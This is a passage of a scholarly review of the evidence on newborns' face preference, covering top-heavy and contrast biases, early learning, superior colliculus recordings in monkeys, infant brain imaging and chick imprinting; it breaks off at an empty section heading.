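In the experiments by Umilta and colleagues, every face-like pattern that infants preferred had two squares above and one below, and every less preferred pattern had the reverse arrangement. The infants might have been responding to that difference alone, rather than to the resemblance to a face. Simion, Turati, Macchi Cassia and others in Padua set out to separate the two explanations.

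Simion and colleagues first tested patterns that look nothing like faces, made of five black squares inside a square frame. The squares formed a T, for example, or a cluster of four above one. Infants one to four days old preferred each pattern with more squares at the top to the same pattern upside down. In *Newborns’ Preference for Faces* (2002), Turati, Simion and colleagues then put three squares inside a head-shaped outline and ran three experiments on infants whose average ages were between 55 and 68 hours.

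| Comparison | Infants | Average looking time | Looked longer at the pattern named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy or bottom-heavy, neither face-like | 16 | 53.9 s and 37.6 s | 13 |
| Face-like or top-heavy but not face-like | 15 | 41.1 s and 34.7 s (not significant) | 9 |
| Upside-down face high in the outline or upright face low in the outline | 15 | 44.2 s and 22.9 s | 12 |

Macchi Cassia and colleagues obtained a similar result with photographs. According to *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015), newborns preferred a scrambled face with more features at the top to an intact one. Three-month-olds preferred the real face, so whatever guides newborns does not fully explain what older infants do.

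Turati and colleagues also point out that Kleiner's face was top-heavy, whereas the less-preferred hybrid was nearly symmetrical. The 69% preference is still a problem for the linear systems model, but it is no longer evidence for a template in particular.

The case against the template is weaker than it looks from the table. In the second experiment, the infants looked at the face-like pattern for slightly longer on average, and 11 of the 15 looked at it more often. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest preference for the face. In the third experiment, the upright face was squashed into the lower part of the head, with its eyes lower than in any real face. A template that includes the position of the eyes within the head would not match that pattern either. Turati and colleagues concede that a very loose template might fit their results, but they argue that it would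 have to be implausibly loose to fit the results with the five-square patterns as well. A single bias toward top-heavy patterns explains all of these results.

The origin of that bias is uncertain. Simion's group suggested that newborns see better in the upper part of the visual field, perhaps because the superior colliculus plays a large part in exploring it. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* attributes this advantage to more receptors in the part of the retina that sees the upper field. But Turati and colleagues allow that newborns might instead see better in the lower field. In that case, a top-heavy pattern would look balanced to them, and they might prefer it because they like balanced patterns. Since better vision in either field could explain the bias, neither possibility gives this kind of explanation much support yet.

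Another difficulty with explaining the bias by better vision in the upper visual field is that the preference for top-heavy patterns has appeared only with a high-contrast border around the elements, as Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) note in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*. Better vision in the upper field should favour elements there with or without a border. Infants seem to respond to how the elements are distributed within an object, which makes the bias more like a face detector than its name suggests. Simion's group has since described a second bias, for *congruent* patterns, which have more elements at the wider end of their outline, as a face does.

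### Dark features and a direct gaze

Until 2005, experimenters always drew faces with dark features on a light background. Farroni and colleagues asked what would happen if they reversed the two. Light usually comes from above and casts shadows around the eyes and mouth of a real face. The iris is also darker than the white of the eye. A bias that evolved to find faces, or to find eyes looking at the infant, should therefore require dark features, while one that responds only to the number of elements should work equally well with light ones.

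Researchers tested 105 newborns aged 13 hours to seven days in a series of experiments. When the patterns were three black squares in a white head, the infants looked longer at the upright pattern than at the inverted one. With white squares in a black head, they had no preference. They still had none when the researchers changed the bright background to grey, in case it had been distracting them from the black head. The researchers then put a small black square inside each white one, like an iris in an eye. The preference returned in the group of 12 infants who saw this version, who looked at the upright pattern an average of 17.3 times and the inverted one 12.1 times. With photographs, infants preferred the upright face only if the areas around its eyes and mouth were darker than the rest of the face.

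Simion and Di Giorgio reply that a missing preference proves little. People tend to see black regions as objects and white regions as background, so reversing the contrast might have made the pattern hard to make out. Farroni's group can answer that the infants had no trouble with the black head once it contained small black squares, even though the squares made the picture darker. But the squares also added edges, and if these made the pattern easier to see, an ordinary top-heavy bias could have taken effect again.

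The two sides may be describing nearly the same bias. A bias for dark elements in the upper half of a lighter object would fit most of the results from both laboratories. It would contain a little more information about faces than the top-heavy account allows, but less than Morton and Johnson's three blobs do.

Adults also detect faces better if the features are dark. Stein, Peelen and Sterzer (2011), in *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, flashed bright patterns into one eye so that people could not at first see a face shown to the other. People saw upright faces sooner than inverted ones, but this advantage shrank greatly if the contrast was reversed or the face was lit from below. Each experiment had 13 participants. The similarity to newborns may have the same origin, but adults have spent decades looking at faces lit from above and could have learned to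 expect dark features.

The evidence that newborns seek eye contact in particular is weaker. In Farroni's earlier experiments, newborns preferred a face looking straight at them to one looking away, and other researchers found that they prefer open eyes to closed ones. Simion and Di Giorgio object that the faces in these experiments also differed in low-level properties such as spatial frequency. They add that newborns did not prefer a monkey's face with human eyes over the same face with monkey eyes, or a human face over a monkey's face with similar contrast. In *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, infants at high risk for autism spent about 47% of their looking time on the direct gaze as newborns and 58% at four months.

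Direct gaze may affect what newborns learn even if it doesn't reliably attract them. In *Cues for Early Social Skills*, newborns saw a talking face and were later shown that face and a new one. Of the 12 infants who had seen the speaker look straight at them, 10 looked longer at the familiar face (41.4 seconds on average, against 27.4 for the new one), compared with only 4 of the 12 who had seen the speaker look away. The groups are very small, and the infants may simply have been more attentive when the speaker looked at them.

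### The way animals move

Newborns are also sensitive to how living things move. The usual test uses a *point-light display*, a film that reduces a moving animal to a few dots on its body and limbs. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) found that chicks hatched in darkness approach such displays the first time they see them. The chicks approached the dots whether they moved like a hen or a cat.

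Simion and colleagues tested the idea in human newborns, using the same kind of display. According to the review *I like the way you move*, three-day-olds turned toward biological motion in preference to other kinds. *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that two-day-olds preferred the dots of a walking hen to a rigidly moving object and to the same hen upside down. But they had no preference between the walking hen and a version with its dots scrambled, so they were probably responding to how individual dots moved rather than to the shape of a body.

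*Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* (Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues, 2007) reports the opposite preference. Infants watched single dots that either followed or broke the relation between speed and curvature found in human movement, and they looked longer at the dots that broke it. The researchers suggest that this motion surprised the infants because they expected the biological kind. That may be right, but if longer looking at either kind of motion counts as sensitivity to biological motion, we can't use looking times to determine which kind attracts newborns.

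A bias toward biological motion contains no information about faces, but it would help an infant find people. It may also contribute to apparent preferences for faces. In Khan and colleagues' recent comparison of a smiling woman with a Newton's cradle, for example, only the woman moved as people do.

### What infants learn in the first days

Newborns learn about faces quickly. Bushnell, Sai and Mullin found that infants less than two days old prefer their mother's face. Reynolds and Roth describe an experiment in which infants about 45 hours old, who had spent an average of only four hours with their mothers, looked longer at their mother than at a stranger. After seeing their mother's face repeatedly, the infants switched to looking longer at the stranger, which shows that they could tell the two apart and that the preference was easy to change.

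The mother's voice seems to matter for this learning. In another series of experiments, newborns preferred their mother's face only if they had heard her speak between birth and the test. Infants hear their mother's voice in the womb, so after birth the familiar voice may help them learn which face goes with it.

*What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?* (Damon, Laboissière and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence for the learning account. The researchers showed adult and newborn faces to two- to five-day-old White infants in France. Most of the faces an infant sees in a maternity ward belong to adults. The 21 infants who saw upright White faces strongly preferred the adults (d = 0.95, meaning about five in six would prefer adults if the preferences followed a bell curve). The 22 infants who saw Chinese faces had no such preference,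 and neither did the 23 who saw the White faces upside down.

Damon and colleagues conclude that the infants preferred the adult faces because they were familiar. A three-blob template or a top-heavy bias would not predict this preference, since adults and newborns of both races have two eyes above a mouth. If the infants had liked some feature of adult faces, such as their proportions, they would probably have preferred the Chinese adults too. Heron-Delaney, Damon and colleagues had already found the same pattern in infants aged three and a half and six months, when experience is a more obvious explanation (*An adult face bias in infants that is modulated by face race*).

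This conclusion doesn't fit easily with *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces*, which found that newborns have no preference between faces of their own race and those of another. If a few days of experience are enough to make White adults more attractive to newborns than White infants, it is not obvious why they don't also make White adults more attractive than adults of another race. Perhaps newborns learn the difference between adult and infant faces sooner. With groups of about 20, the experiment may also have missed a weaker preference in the infants who saw Chinese or inverted faces.

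Even if Damon and colleagues are right, they have explained only why infants who have already seen many faces prefer one kind of face to another. Their account doesn't explain why infants with a median age of nine minutes followed a drawing of a face farther than a scrambled one. A template that turned infants' eyes toward faces from birth would give them experience from which they could learn to prefer adult faces by the second day.

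Morton and Johnson's arguments against learning apply mainly to that first hour. They point out that the delivery staff wore face masks and that the preference did not increase with age. They also cite an experiment in which Slater, Rose and Morison found no sign that newborns who had seen a solid object recognised a flat picture of it. If newborns cannot connect the two, seeing real faces would not help them with a drawing. Infants who prefer pictures of adults because of the adults they have met must connect real faces with pictures, so the results of Damon and colleagues count against this last argument. Those results do not affect the other two arguments. However, half-covered faces are still faces, and the preference could stop growing if the infants learned it within minutes or if something else, such as tiredness, reduced it in the older ones.

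Most of the evidence for the top-heavy bias comes from infants who had already seen faces. Those tested by Turati and colleagues had one to four days of experience, and the researchers acknowledge that seeing faces might have taught the infants to like top-heavy patterns, rather than a liking for such patterns drawing them to faces.

### How much an infant must be born with

The dispute continues, and *Origins of neonates' face preference* (Dong and Zhang, 2026), an editorial on it, still presents the choice as one between mechanisms specific to faces and general ones. But the surviving accounts differ less than that choice suggests, because none of them requires an infant to be born with much information.

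A template needs only the rough size and positions of two or three dark blobs. A top-heavy bias needs only a comparison between the upper and lower halves of an object, plus a preference for dark elements if Farroni and colleagues are right. The binocular correlation model needs no stored description of a face, only that the newborn's own eyes are a certain distance apart. It would also need an upper-field bias to explain the effect of turning a face upside down. Rapid learning needs no inborn information about faces either, but it needs a system that can pick them out and remember them within minutes of birth.

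Farroni and colleagues argue that a bias should be judged by how well it picks out faces in a newborn's usual surroundings. Few objects there other than faces are top-heavy, with dark spots on a light background. If a bias toward such objects turns the infant's eyes to people often enough, the system that learns from those looks would receive much the same experience as it would with a face template.

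## Brain recordings and the dispute over a subcortical route

If newborns need so little information to pick out a face, the circuit that does it could be small and simple. Supporters of the two-process theory usually place it below the cortex, in the superior colliculus. They propose that it receives a coarse image directly from the eye and guides the cortex in learning about faces. Its signals would travel from the colliculus to the *pulvinar*, a part of the thalamus, and from there to the amygdala and the cortex.

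The original evidence for this *subcortical route* was indirect. The review *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues that newborns turn toward faces while much of the cortex is still immature, and that subcortical structures very likely control their eye movements at that age. In 1998 Simion and colleagues found that newborns' preference for faces depends on the outer half of each eye's field of view, which feeds preferentially into the subcortical pathway. Further evidence comes from *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, respond to things they report not seeing. Burra and colleagues found that the amygdala of a patient who had lost the visual cortex on both sides still responded to direct gaze.

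None of these researchers recorded from the colliculus, and physiologists had long believed that its neurons register an object's location but not its shape.

### Face signals in the monkey colliculus

Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus in two adult macaques. The monkeys looked at 49 pictures: 35 photographs of human faces, three line drawings of faces, four face-like patterns of dark blobs on a bright oval, three eye-like patterns and four simple shapes. Of these neurons, 216 responded, and the team tested 112 of those with all 49 pictures.

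Nearly all of the 112 neurons responded more to some pictures than to others, but none was a "face neuron". One typical cell responded about as strongly to a square as to the blob patterns. A signal for faces emerged only when the researchers combined the neurons' activity. On average, the neurons responded to the blob patterns after 28 milliseconds and to photographs of faces after about 50. In the first 25 milliseconds, their combined activity distinguished the blob patterns from the other pictures, but did not yet distinguish the other pictures from one another. Blurring the pictures did not change the strength of the responses, while scrambling them made the responses slower. This is roughly what we would expect of a detector that works on a coarse image.

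The blob patterns were much brighter than the photographs, and the colliculus responds faster to brighter things. But it responded more slowly to the square and the eye-like patterns, which were at least as bright as the blobs, so brightness cannot be the whole explanation. The monkeys had also trained for about eleven months to tell such pictures apart, so we can't tell from the recordings how their colliculus would have responded without training.

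In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020), the same laboratory compared upright patterns with inverted ones, which Nguyen and colleagues had not done. The team put the same eyes, eyebrows and mouth inside four outlines, including a star and a square. They arranged the features as an upright face, as an inverted face or at random, and left some outlines empty. They also reversed the contrast of every picture. The 146 neurons they tested responded faster and more strongly to the face-like arrangements than to the others, but whether the face was upright or inverted made almost no difference. The combined activity separated upright faces from inverted ones only between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and this analysis used just the 32 neurons that responded best to the centre of the visual field.

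Le and colleagues interpret this as a broadly tuned face template. Such a template fits poorly with newborns' preference for faces, which depends on both orientation and contrast. The neurons might instead have been responding to order or symmetry, which upright and inverted faces share and random features lack. Another problem is that neurons covering the edge of vision, where CONSPEC is supposed to work, responded as much to random features as to faces in the first 100 milliseconds.

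### Silencing the relay to the cortex

A second laboratory, at the US National Eye Institute, obtained a clearer face signal with better-matched pictures. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023 preprint; published in *Neuron* in 2024), Yu, Katz and colleagues used 150 photographs of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the five groups for contrast, size and the amount of coarse and fine detail. Two adult macaques stared at a central point while the pictures appeared about 8 degrees to the side.

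The 222 neurons began responding after about 40 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, roughly half of them distinguished between kinds of object, and almost all of those responded most to faces. Neurons in the face-selective regions of the temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to do this. After 110 milliseconds, more of the colliculus neurons distinguished between kinds of object, but about as many responded most to fruit or manufactured objects as to faces.

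To measure how much the neurons jointly conveyed, the researchers trained a *classifier*, a program that guesses from the neurons' activity which kind of picture the monkey saw. In its simplest form, a classifier gives each neuron's spike count xᵢ a weight wᵢ and guesses "face" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > b,

where b is a threshold. The researchers fitted the classifier to some presentations and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising them. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier beat chance from 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, reached 80% accuracy by 60 milliseconds and peaked at 92% at 100 milliseconds.

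It was much worse at telling upright faces from inverted ones, with 59% accuracy in the early part of the response and 67% later. Orientation therefore had a small effect on these neurons, though accuracy alone does not show which orientation they favoured. As in the earlier recordings, the fastest signal contains little information about orientation, the feature that best characterises the newborn preference.

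Yu and colleagues then tested where the face signal comes from. Signals from the eye can reach the colliculus directly, along nerve fibres from the retina, or indirectly, through the *lateral geniculate nucleus*, a relay in the thalamus, and then V1. If the direct fibres carry the face signal, silencing the relay should leave the signal intact. The team injected the relay with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons but not passing fibres. The monkeys then failed to look at 90% of the targets in the affected part of the visual field, compared with 13% before the injection.

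In the 114 colliculus neurons recorded before and during the injections, visual responses nearly disappeared, whatever the picture showed. The neurons stayed active when there was nothing to see, so the drug had not simply shut them down. Because no known fibres run from the relay to the colliculus in primates, the signal almost certainly passes through the visual cortex.

In the adult macaque, then, the face signal does not come straight from the eye. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that responses faster than about 50 milliseconds might come directly from the retina, because neurons in V1 take an average of 66 milliseconds to respond. But the injections abolished even the earliest responses, so a fast response is poor evidence of a direct route from the retina.

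The colliculus's early face signal seems to depend on the cortex's edge detectors but not on its face-selective regions, which respond later. Yu and colleagues built a model of V1 from filters that each respond to edges of a particular width, position and orientation. A classifier that used only the filters' outputs picked out faces with about 80% accuracy, close to what the colliculus achieved in its early response. A similar model of the relay did much worse.

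People with blindsight retain some vision without V1, but that vision does not necessarily depend on the direct route through the colliculus. The lateral geniculate nucleus also has some connections to visual areas beyond V1, and Schmid and colleagues presented evidence from monkeys in their 2010 paper *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus*. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey* describes an animal with extensive natural damage to V1 whose temporal cortex still responded to faces in the usual places. The researchers compared faces only with a grey screen, so the response may not have been specific to faces.

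### From adult monkeys to newborns

These recordings cannot settle what a newborn has, because an adult's colliculus may differ from a newborn's. The direct fibres from the retina might matter more at birth, while the cortex is immature, and lose their influence as the cortex takes over. Or a newborn's colliculus might have no preference for faces, and the adult preference might result from years of looking at them. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who did not take part in the work, said that the same finding in newborn monkeys would settle the developmental debate. Katz, one of the researchers, said it is still unclear what the direct fibres do.

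The idea that the colliculus influences the cortex has more support. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) silenced part of the colliculus while recording from a *face patch*, a region of visual cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects. Their conference abstract, *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, reports that neurons in the patch then distinguished faces from other things less well, mainly between 70 and 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared and mainly in the part of the visual field that the silenced tissue covered. The silencing also affected neurons that respond most to bodies, though less.

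The colliculus helps to direct attention, and an animal that attends less to a place will probably process everything there less well. That would explain why the effect extended to bodies. An effect on attention would also be enough for the two-process theory, which requires only that the colliculus draw the infant's attention to faces over other things. But reducing a mature region's responses for an hour is very different from shaping the region as it develops. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024), Krauzlis suggested that the circuit "may actually drive the development" of face recognition, but he offered this as a belief, and the experiments did not test it.

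The same laboratory has since looked for signals about emotion. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), another conference abstract, reports that facial expression changed the responses of 10–15% of colliculus neurons after about 50 milliseconds, and that most of these neurons responded most strongly to threat or fear. It again reports a preference for faces, in about half of the neurons that responded to pictures. A preprint from September 2026, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), divides the expression-sensitive neurons into two groups with little overlap. One group quickly favours threatening faces, and the other favours fearful faces after a delay.

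The researchers believe that these neurons supply a missing link in the subcortical route to the amygdala. That may be true for the part of the route after the colliculus. But given the effect of silencing the relay, the information has probably passed through V1 before it reaches these neurons.

### Many roads to the amygdala

Much of the argument about a subcortical route has concerned fear in adults rather than faces in newborns. In 2010 Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs challenged the idea that emotional sights depend on a special fast pathway through the colliculus and pulvinar to the amygdala. The review *The Language, Tone and Prosody of Emotions* summarises the objections. One is that the cortex also has shortcuts, including connections that skip stages of visual processing, so a fast response need not be subcortical. Another is that a patient with damage to both amygdalae could process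 fearful faces normally. If the advantage of emotional faces survives without the amygdala, a pathway that ends there can't be essential to it.

Defenders reply that having many cortical pathways does not rule out a subcortical one. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* accepts that several parallel routes reach the amygdala through the cortex, and cites human recordings that fit a two-pathway model better than a one-pathway model. In one of those studies, Rudrauf and colleagues used magnetic recordings to track the brain's response to arousing pictures, and found that models with a shortcut predicted it best. But the shortcut could have run between distant parts of the cortex, so the recordings support a fast route without establishing that it is subcortical.

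Pessoa and Adolphs's objections weaken the theory of fear more than the theory of newborn looking. The colliculus can turn an infant's eyes by sending a signal to the eye muscles, without involving the amygdala. The patient's normal responses therefore do not count against CONSPEC, but they do count against the more ambitious version of the theory, in which a signal through the amygdala marks faces as important and helps determine which parts of the cortex will specialise in them. However, an adult who manages without an amygdala may have needed one as an infant.

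### Recording from the newborn brain

The most direct challenge to a subcortical detector in newborns comes from *electroencephalography* (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) tested awake, attentive infants aged one to four days. The infants saw simple face-like patterns, upright or inverted, appear and disappear in a slow, regular rhythm.

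The regular rhythm makes it possible to find a small response in a noisy recording, a method called *frequency tagging*. If a pattern appears f times per second, brain activity that follows it should also repeat f times per second. The power of the recording x(t) at that frequency is

P(f) = |Σₜ x(t) e^(−2πift)|².

Eye movements, wriggling and unrelated brain activity spread their power over many frequencies, while the response to the pattern forms a narrow peak at f. A newborn's short stretches of attention can therefore be enough to produce a useful peak.

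According to Buiatti's summary of the work, *face processing in newborns*, the peak over the back of the head was clearly higher for upright patterns than for inverted ones. The team estimated that the difference came from a network mostly in the right hemisphere that partly overlapped with the adult face network. They concluded that a cortical route for faces already works in newborns.

The estimate is the weakest part of this evidence. An EEG cap measures a limited number of voltages v, and the researcher wants to know the currents j at thousands of points inside the head. If L describes how current at each point affects each electrode, then

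v = Lj + noise.

Many different patterns of current produce the same voltages, so the equation has no unique solution. Researchers get one by adding an assumption. A common choice is to prefer small currents, by finding the j that minimises

‖v − Lj‖² + λ‖j‖²,

where λ determines how heavily large currents count against a solution. Many versions also allow only sources in the cortex. A method of that kind will always produce a cortical answer, even if the colliculus detected the pattern first. The colliculus is also so deep that its activity hardly registers at the scalp. Kobylkov and Vallortigara acknowledge that EEG gives only an approximate location, and Vallortigara was himself one of the researchers on the EEG study.

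Even if the difference arises in the cortex, it might result from detection rather than cause it. Infants prefer upright patterns, so they probably attend to them more, and attention strengthens the cortex's response to almost anything. A detector in the colliculus that made infants attend to upright patterns could produce the same recording. It is also unclear whether the cortex was responding to a face or to top-heaviness, since only the upright patterns were top-heavy.

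An earlier experiment, *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, measured blood oxygen in the cortex of newborns. Part of the cortex responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm. The response was related to the newborns' age in hours, which the researchers thought might reflect the infants' brief experience of face-to-face contact. Morton and Johnson's newborns, by contrast, did not follow faces any further as they got older. If both results are right, turning toward faces and the cortical response to them develop on different timetables in the first days, as we would expect if they depend on different systems. But the samples were small and the tasks very different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

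Experiments on older infants also complicate the claim that the cortex is ready for faces at birth. In *Rapid categorization of natural face images in the infant right hemisphere*, 15 infants aged four to six months watched photographs change six times per second, with a face as every fifth image. A response at 6 cycles per second shows that the brain registers the images, and a response at 1.2, the rate at which faces appeared, shows that it treats faces differently from the rest. The infants had this face response over the right hemisphere. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which used a similar method with four age groups of 14 to 17 infants, face responses appeared only after four months.

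Newborns' cortex distinguished an upright pattern from an inverted one, while three-month-olds' did not distinguish faces from other objects, but the tests made very different demands. The newborns saw a few bold shapes that changed slowly, whereas the older infants saw many varied photographs of faces, each for a fraction of a second, and had to register what the faces had in common. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, describe the evidence from this age as mixed, especially when images change rapidly. They designed larger, brighter pictures on smoother backgrounds to give younger infants a better chance of showing a face response. A failure to find face responses with the earlier pictures might therefore reflect poor eyesight as much as an undeveloped face system.

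### Scanning infants

*Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and locates brain activity much better than EEG. It is hard to use with infants, who have to stay awake, watch the screen and keep still. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports a study of 17 infants aged three to eight months, nine of whom provided usable data. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more strongly to faces or scenes, arranged much as they are in adults.

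Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, combined two sets of scans for a larger sample. The infants, aged roughly two to nine months, watched short videos of children's faces, hands and feet, moving toys and landscapes. The researchers examined four regions that respond to faces in adults. One is the *fusiform face area*, on the underside of the brain, which helps adults detect and recognize faces. Another, further back, processes the parts of a face. The other two, in the superior temporal sulcus and the medial prefrontal cortex, are more involved in processing the social meaning of faces.

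Even in the youngest group, aged two to five months, all of these regions except the one for facial parts responded more to faces than to anything else. To avoid a circular result, the researchers used some of each infant's data to choose which spots to examine and the rest to measure their responses. Only 37 of the 65 usable scanning sessions, from 33 infants, contained enough data for this, so the youngest group must have been small.

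These results contradict the older view that face areas need years of practice before they respond to faces, and that social areas start working only after the visual ones mature. *Babies' Brains Are Quick to Recognize Faces*, Kaur's popular account of a later review by Saxe and Kosakowski, goes further and describes infants as socially equipped from birth. The scans can't support that claim, because two-month-olds have already seen faces for hundreds of hours. The scans do fit CONLERN rather well, since Morton and Johnson thought that what it learns begins to guide infants' gaze at about eight weeks.

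Monkeys appear to start with less cortical specialization for faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite scans of one-month-old macaques whose cortex gave only a broad response that was not specific to faces. Scans of monkeys reared without faces, described in the next section, suggest that experience matters a great deal.

Some connections between visual regions might exist before infants learn about faces. The National Eye Institute's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex* (2020) describes scans of infants as young as six days. The regions that will later respond to faces already had coordinated activity, as did those that will later respond to places. The future face regions were more strongly connected to the part of V1 that handles the centre of vision, and the future place regions to the part that handles the periphery. The institute described the newborn brain as apparently "hardwired"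 for both tasks. But coordinated activity is not a response to faces, and the connections may only determine where learning about faces will happen. Infants tend to look straight at faces, so the regions that receive signals from the centre of vision will get the most practice with them.

The comparison with places raises a problem for the idea that face regions need a face detector to start their development. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, published in July 2026, reports that infants between two and nine months old have regions that respond selectively to scenes before they can move around by themselves. Nobody in this debate proposes an inborn detector that turns infants toward rooms and landscapes. If scene regions can form this early from connections and ordinary visual experience, face regions might do so too. A detector could still help with faces, because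 they are small and an infant can easily fail to look at them, whereas a scene is there wherever the infant looks.

### Face areas in people blind from birth

People who have never seen provide a stronger test of how much the location of face areas depends on looking. In 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they touched 3D-printed faces and other objects. The part of the brain where sighted people have the fusiform face area responded selectively to the faces. In 2017 van den Hurk and colleagues had found that sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and scenes also produced distinct patterns of activity in the visual cortex of blind people.

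A visual detector cannot have supplied the region with examples by turning these people's eyes toward faces. Signals from the centre of vision cannot explain why the region specialised either. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that its long-range connections to other parts of the brain determine where it forms. This counts against the 2015 revision's proposal that an early visual pathway helps decide which areas of cortex will handle faces, at least if the pathway is meant to be necessary.

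Blind people hear voices from birth and may touch faces, and those in the study were responding to shapes they could feel, so the study does not show that the brain learns about faces without experience. It also does not show how a sighted infant comes to recognise faces by eye. A visual detector might not be needed to determine where the face area forms, but it could still be important for giving that area enough faces to learn from.

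### If the detector is not subcortical

The definition of CONSPEC doesn't require it to lie in any particular part of the brain. A detector that begins with simple edge filters in V1 and ends with an eye movement from the colliculus would do the same job. It would still be crude and fast, and would still work without the regions that learn individual faces. If a newborn's V1 works well enough to supply the edges, then Yu and colleagues have corrected the theory's proposed pathway without changing its division between detecting faces and learning individual ones.

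The idea that infants stop tracking faces because the maturing cortex suppresses an older pathway would need revising if that pathway already depends on the cortex. The suppression would have to come from other cortical areas, perhaps those that plan eye movements, while V1 keeps sending input to the detector. This is possible, but the change in tracking would no longer be evidence that control passes from the midbrain to the cortex as a whole.

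The theory would be harder to defend if Buiatti and colleagues are right that newborns already process face-like patterns in the network that adults use for faces. The same tissue might then both detect faces and learn about them. Experience would refine a system tuned to faces from the start, and no separate detector would be needed to supply it with examples. However, EEG cannot distinguish this possibility from one in which the cortex responds more to upright patterns because something else has drawn the infant's attention to them.

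Some evidence for a separate role comes from work by Maior and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, in which infant monkeys with early damage to the colliculus behaved less socially toward other monkeys. But an animal that has trouble turning toward anything will also have trouble socializing, so the finding does not show an effect specific to faces. A better test would be to silence the colliculus in newborn monkeys and measure separately how often they turn to faces at the edge of vision and how well they learn faces placed directly in front of them. If the two-process theory is right, silencing should reduce the turning without impairing the learning. Recording from the colliculus of a newborn monkey that had never seen a face, first with the relay to the cortex working and then with it silenced, would show whether the preference for faces exists before experience and whether it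 arises from signals that come straight from the eye.

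## Animals and people deprived of faces early in life

Even the youngest infants in the newborn experiments had been looking around for several minutes, and most had spent a day or more among people. Nobody could ethically keep a human infant from seeing faces for an experiment. With other animals, researchers can use *controlled rearing*, in which they decide what the animal sees or hears from birth or hatching until the test. If an animal that has never seen a face still favours faces, it can't have learned that preference from seeing them.

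A negative result is harder to interpret. An animal that ignores faces after months without them may never have had a preference for them, or it may have lost one through disuse. Deprivation can also harm the senses, and many mammals reared in darkness don't develop normal vision. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues explain in *Face processing in animal models* (2024) that chicks largely avoid these problems. Darkness doesn't impair their visual development, and newly hatched chicks can already see well, walk and seek company. Experimenters can therefore hatch chicks in the dark and test them soon afterwards, before a preference has had much time to fade.

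### Imprinting and the preference for hens

In filial imprinting, newly hatched chicks and ducklings quickly become attached to a conspicuous object they see early on, even a rotating blue box. But Matsushima, Izumi and Vallortigara (2024), in *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder*, report that attachment to an artificial object does not last, and that chicks gradually come to favour more natural objects such as stuffed hens.

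In 1985, Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn exposed some chicks to a red box and others to a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken. A day later, both groups preferred the fowl. Chicks that had only been able to move about also came to prefer it. Hampton and colleagues later found that the preference appears two to five hours after general stimulation, such as activity, handling or hearing a hen's calls.

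In 1988 Johnson and Horn took the stuffed fowl apart to find out what attracted the chicks. The table gives their results as summarised by Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*.

| Alternative to the intact stuffed fowl | What the chicks preferred |
|---|---|
| A plain or striped red box | The fowl |
| A box covered with small pieces of the fowl's skin and feathers | The fowl |
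| A fowl with its parts reassembled in the wrong places, but its face visible | Neither |
| A stuffed duck or polecat | Neither |
| The fowl's head alone, on a rotating box | Neither |

The chicks were attracted to the head, with or without the rest of the body, but not to feathers alone. They were equally attracted to a polecat, which eats chickens, so the preference has little to do with recognising their own kind. In a farmyard or forest, the nearest animal with a visible head is usually the mother, so this failure to distinguish species rarely harms a chick.

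If this preference takes hours to develop, a chick could imprint on the wrong object first, which is a problem for the idea that the preference guides imprinting. It may be more useful for correcting such a mistake. Bolhuis and Trooster found that chicks imprinted on a red box transferred their preference to a stuffed fowl after exposure to it, whereas chicks imprinted on the fowl did not transfer theirs to the box. Boakes and Panter found that chicks imprinted on a live hen would not later imprint on an artificial object.

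To explain this difference, Morton and Johnson suppose that the inborn preference and learning both influence which way the chick walks. A chick trained on a box is pulled toward the box by its training and toward a hen by its inborn preference, so a little experience with a hen may be enough to change its preference. A chick trained on a hen is pulled toward the hen by both, so experience with a box has to outweigh both combined to reverse its preference. This explanation does not require the detector to affect learning directly. Chicks might also learn hens more efficiently than boxes, but Morton and Johnson found no conclusive evidence either way.

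### Losing the learning and keeping the preference

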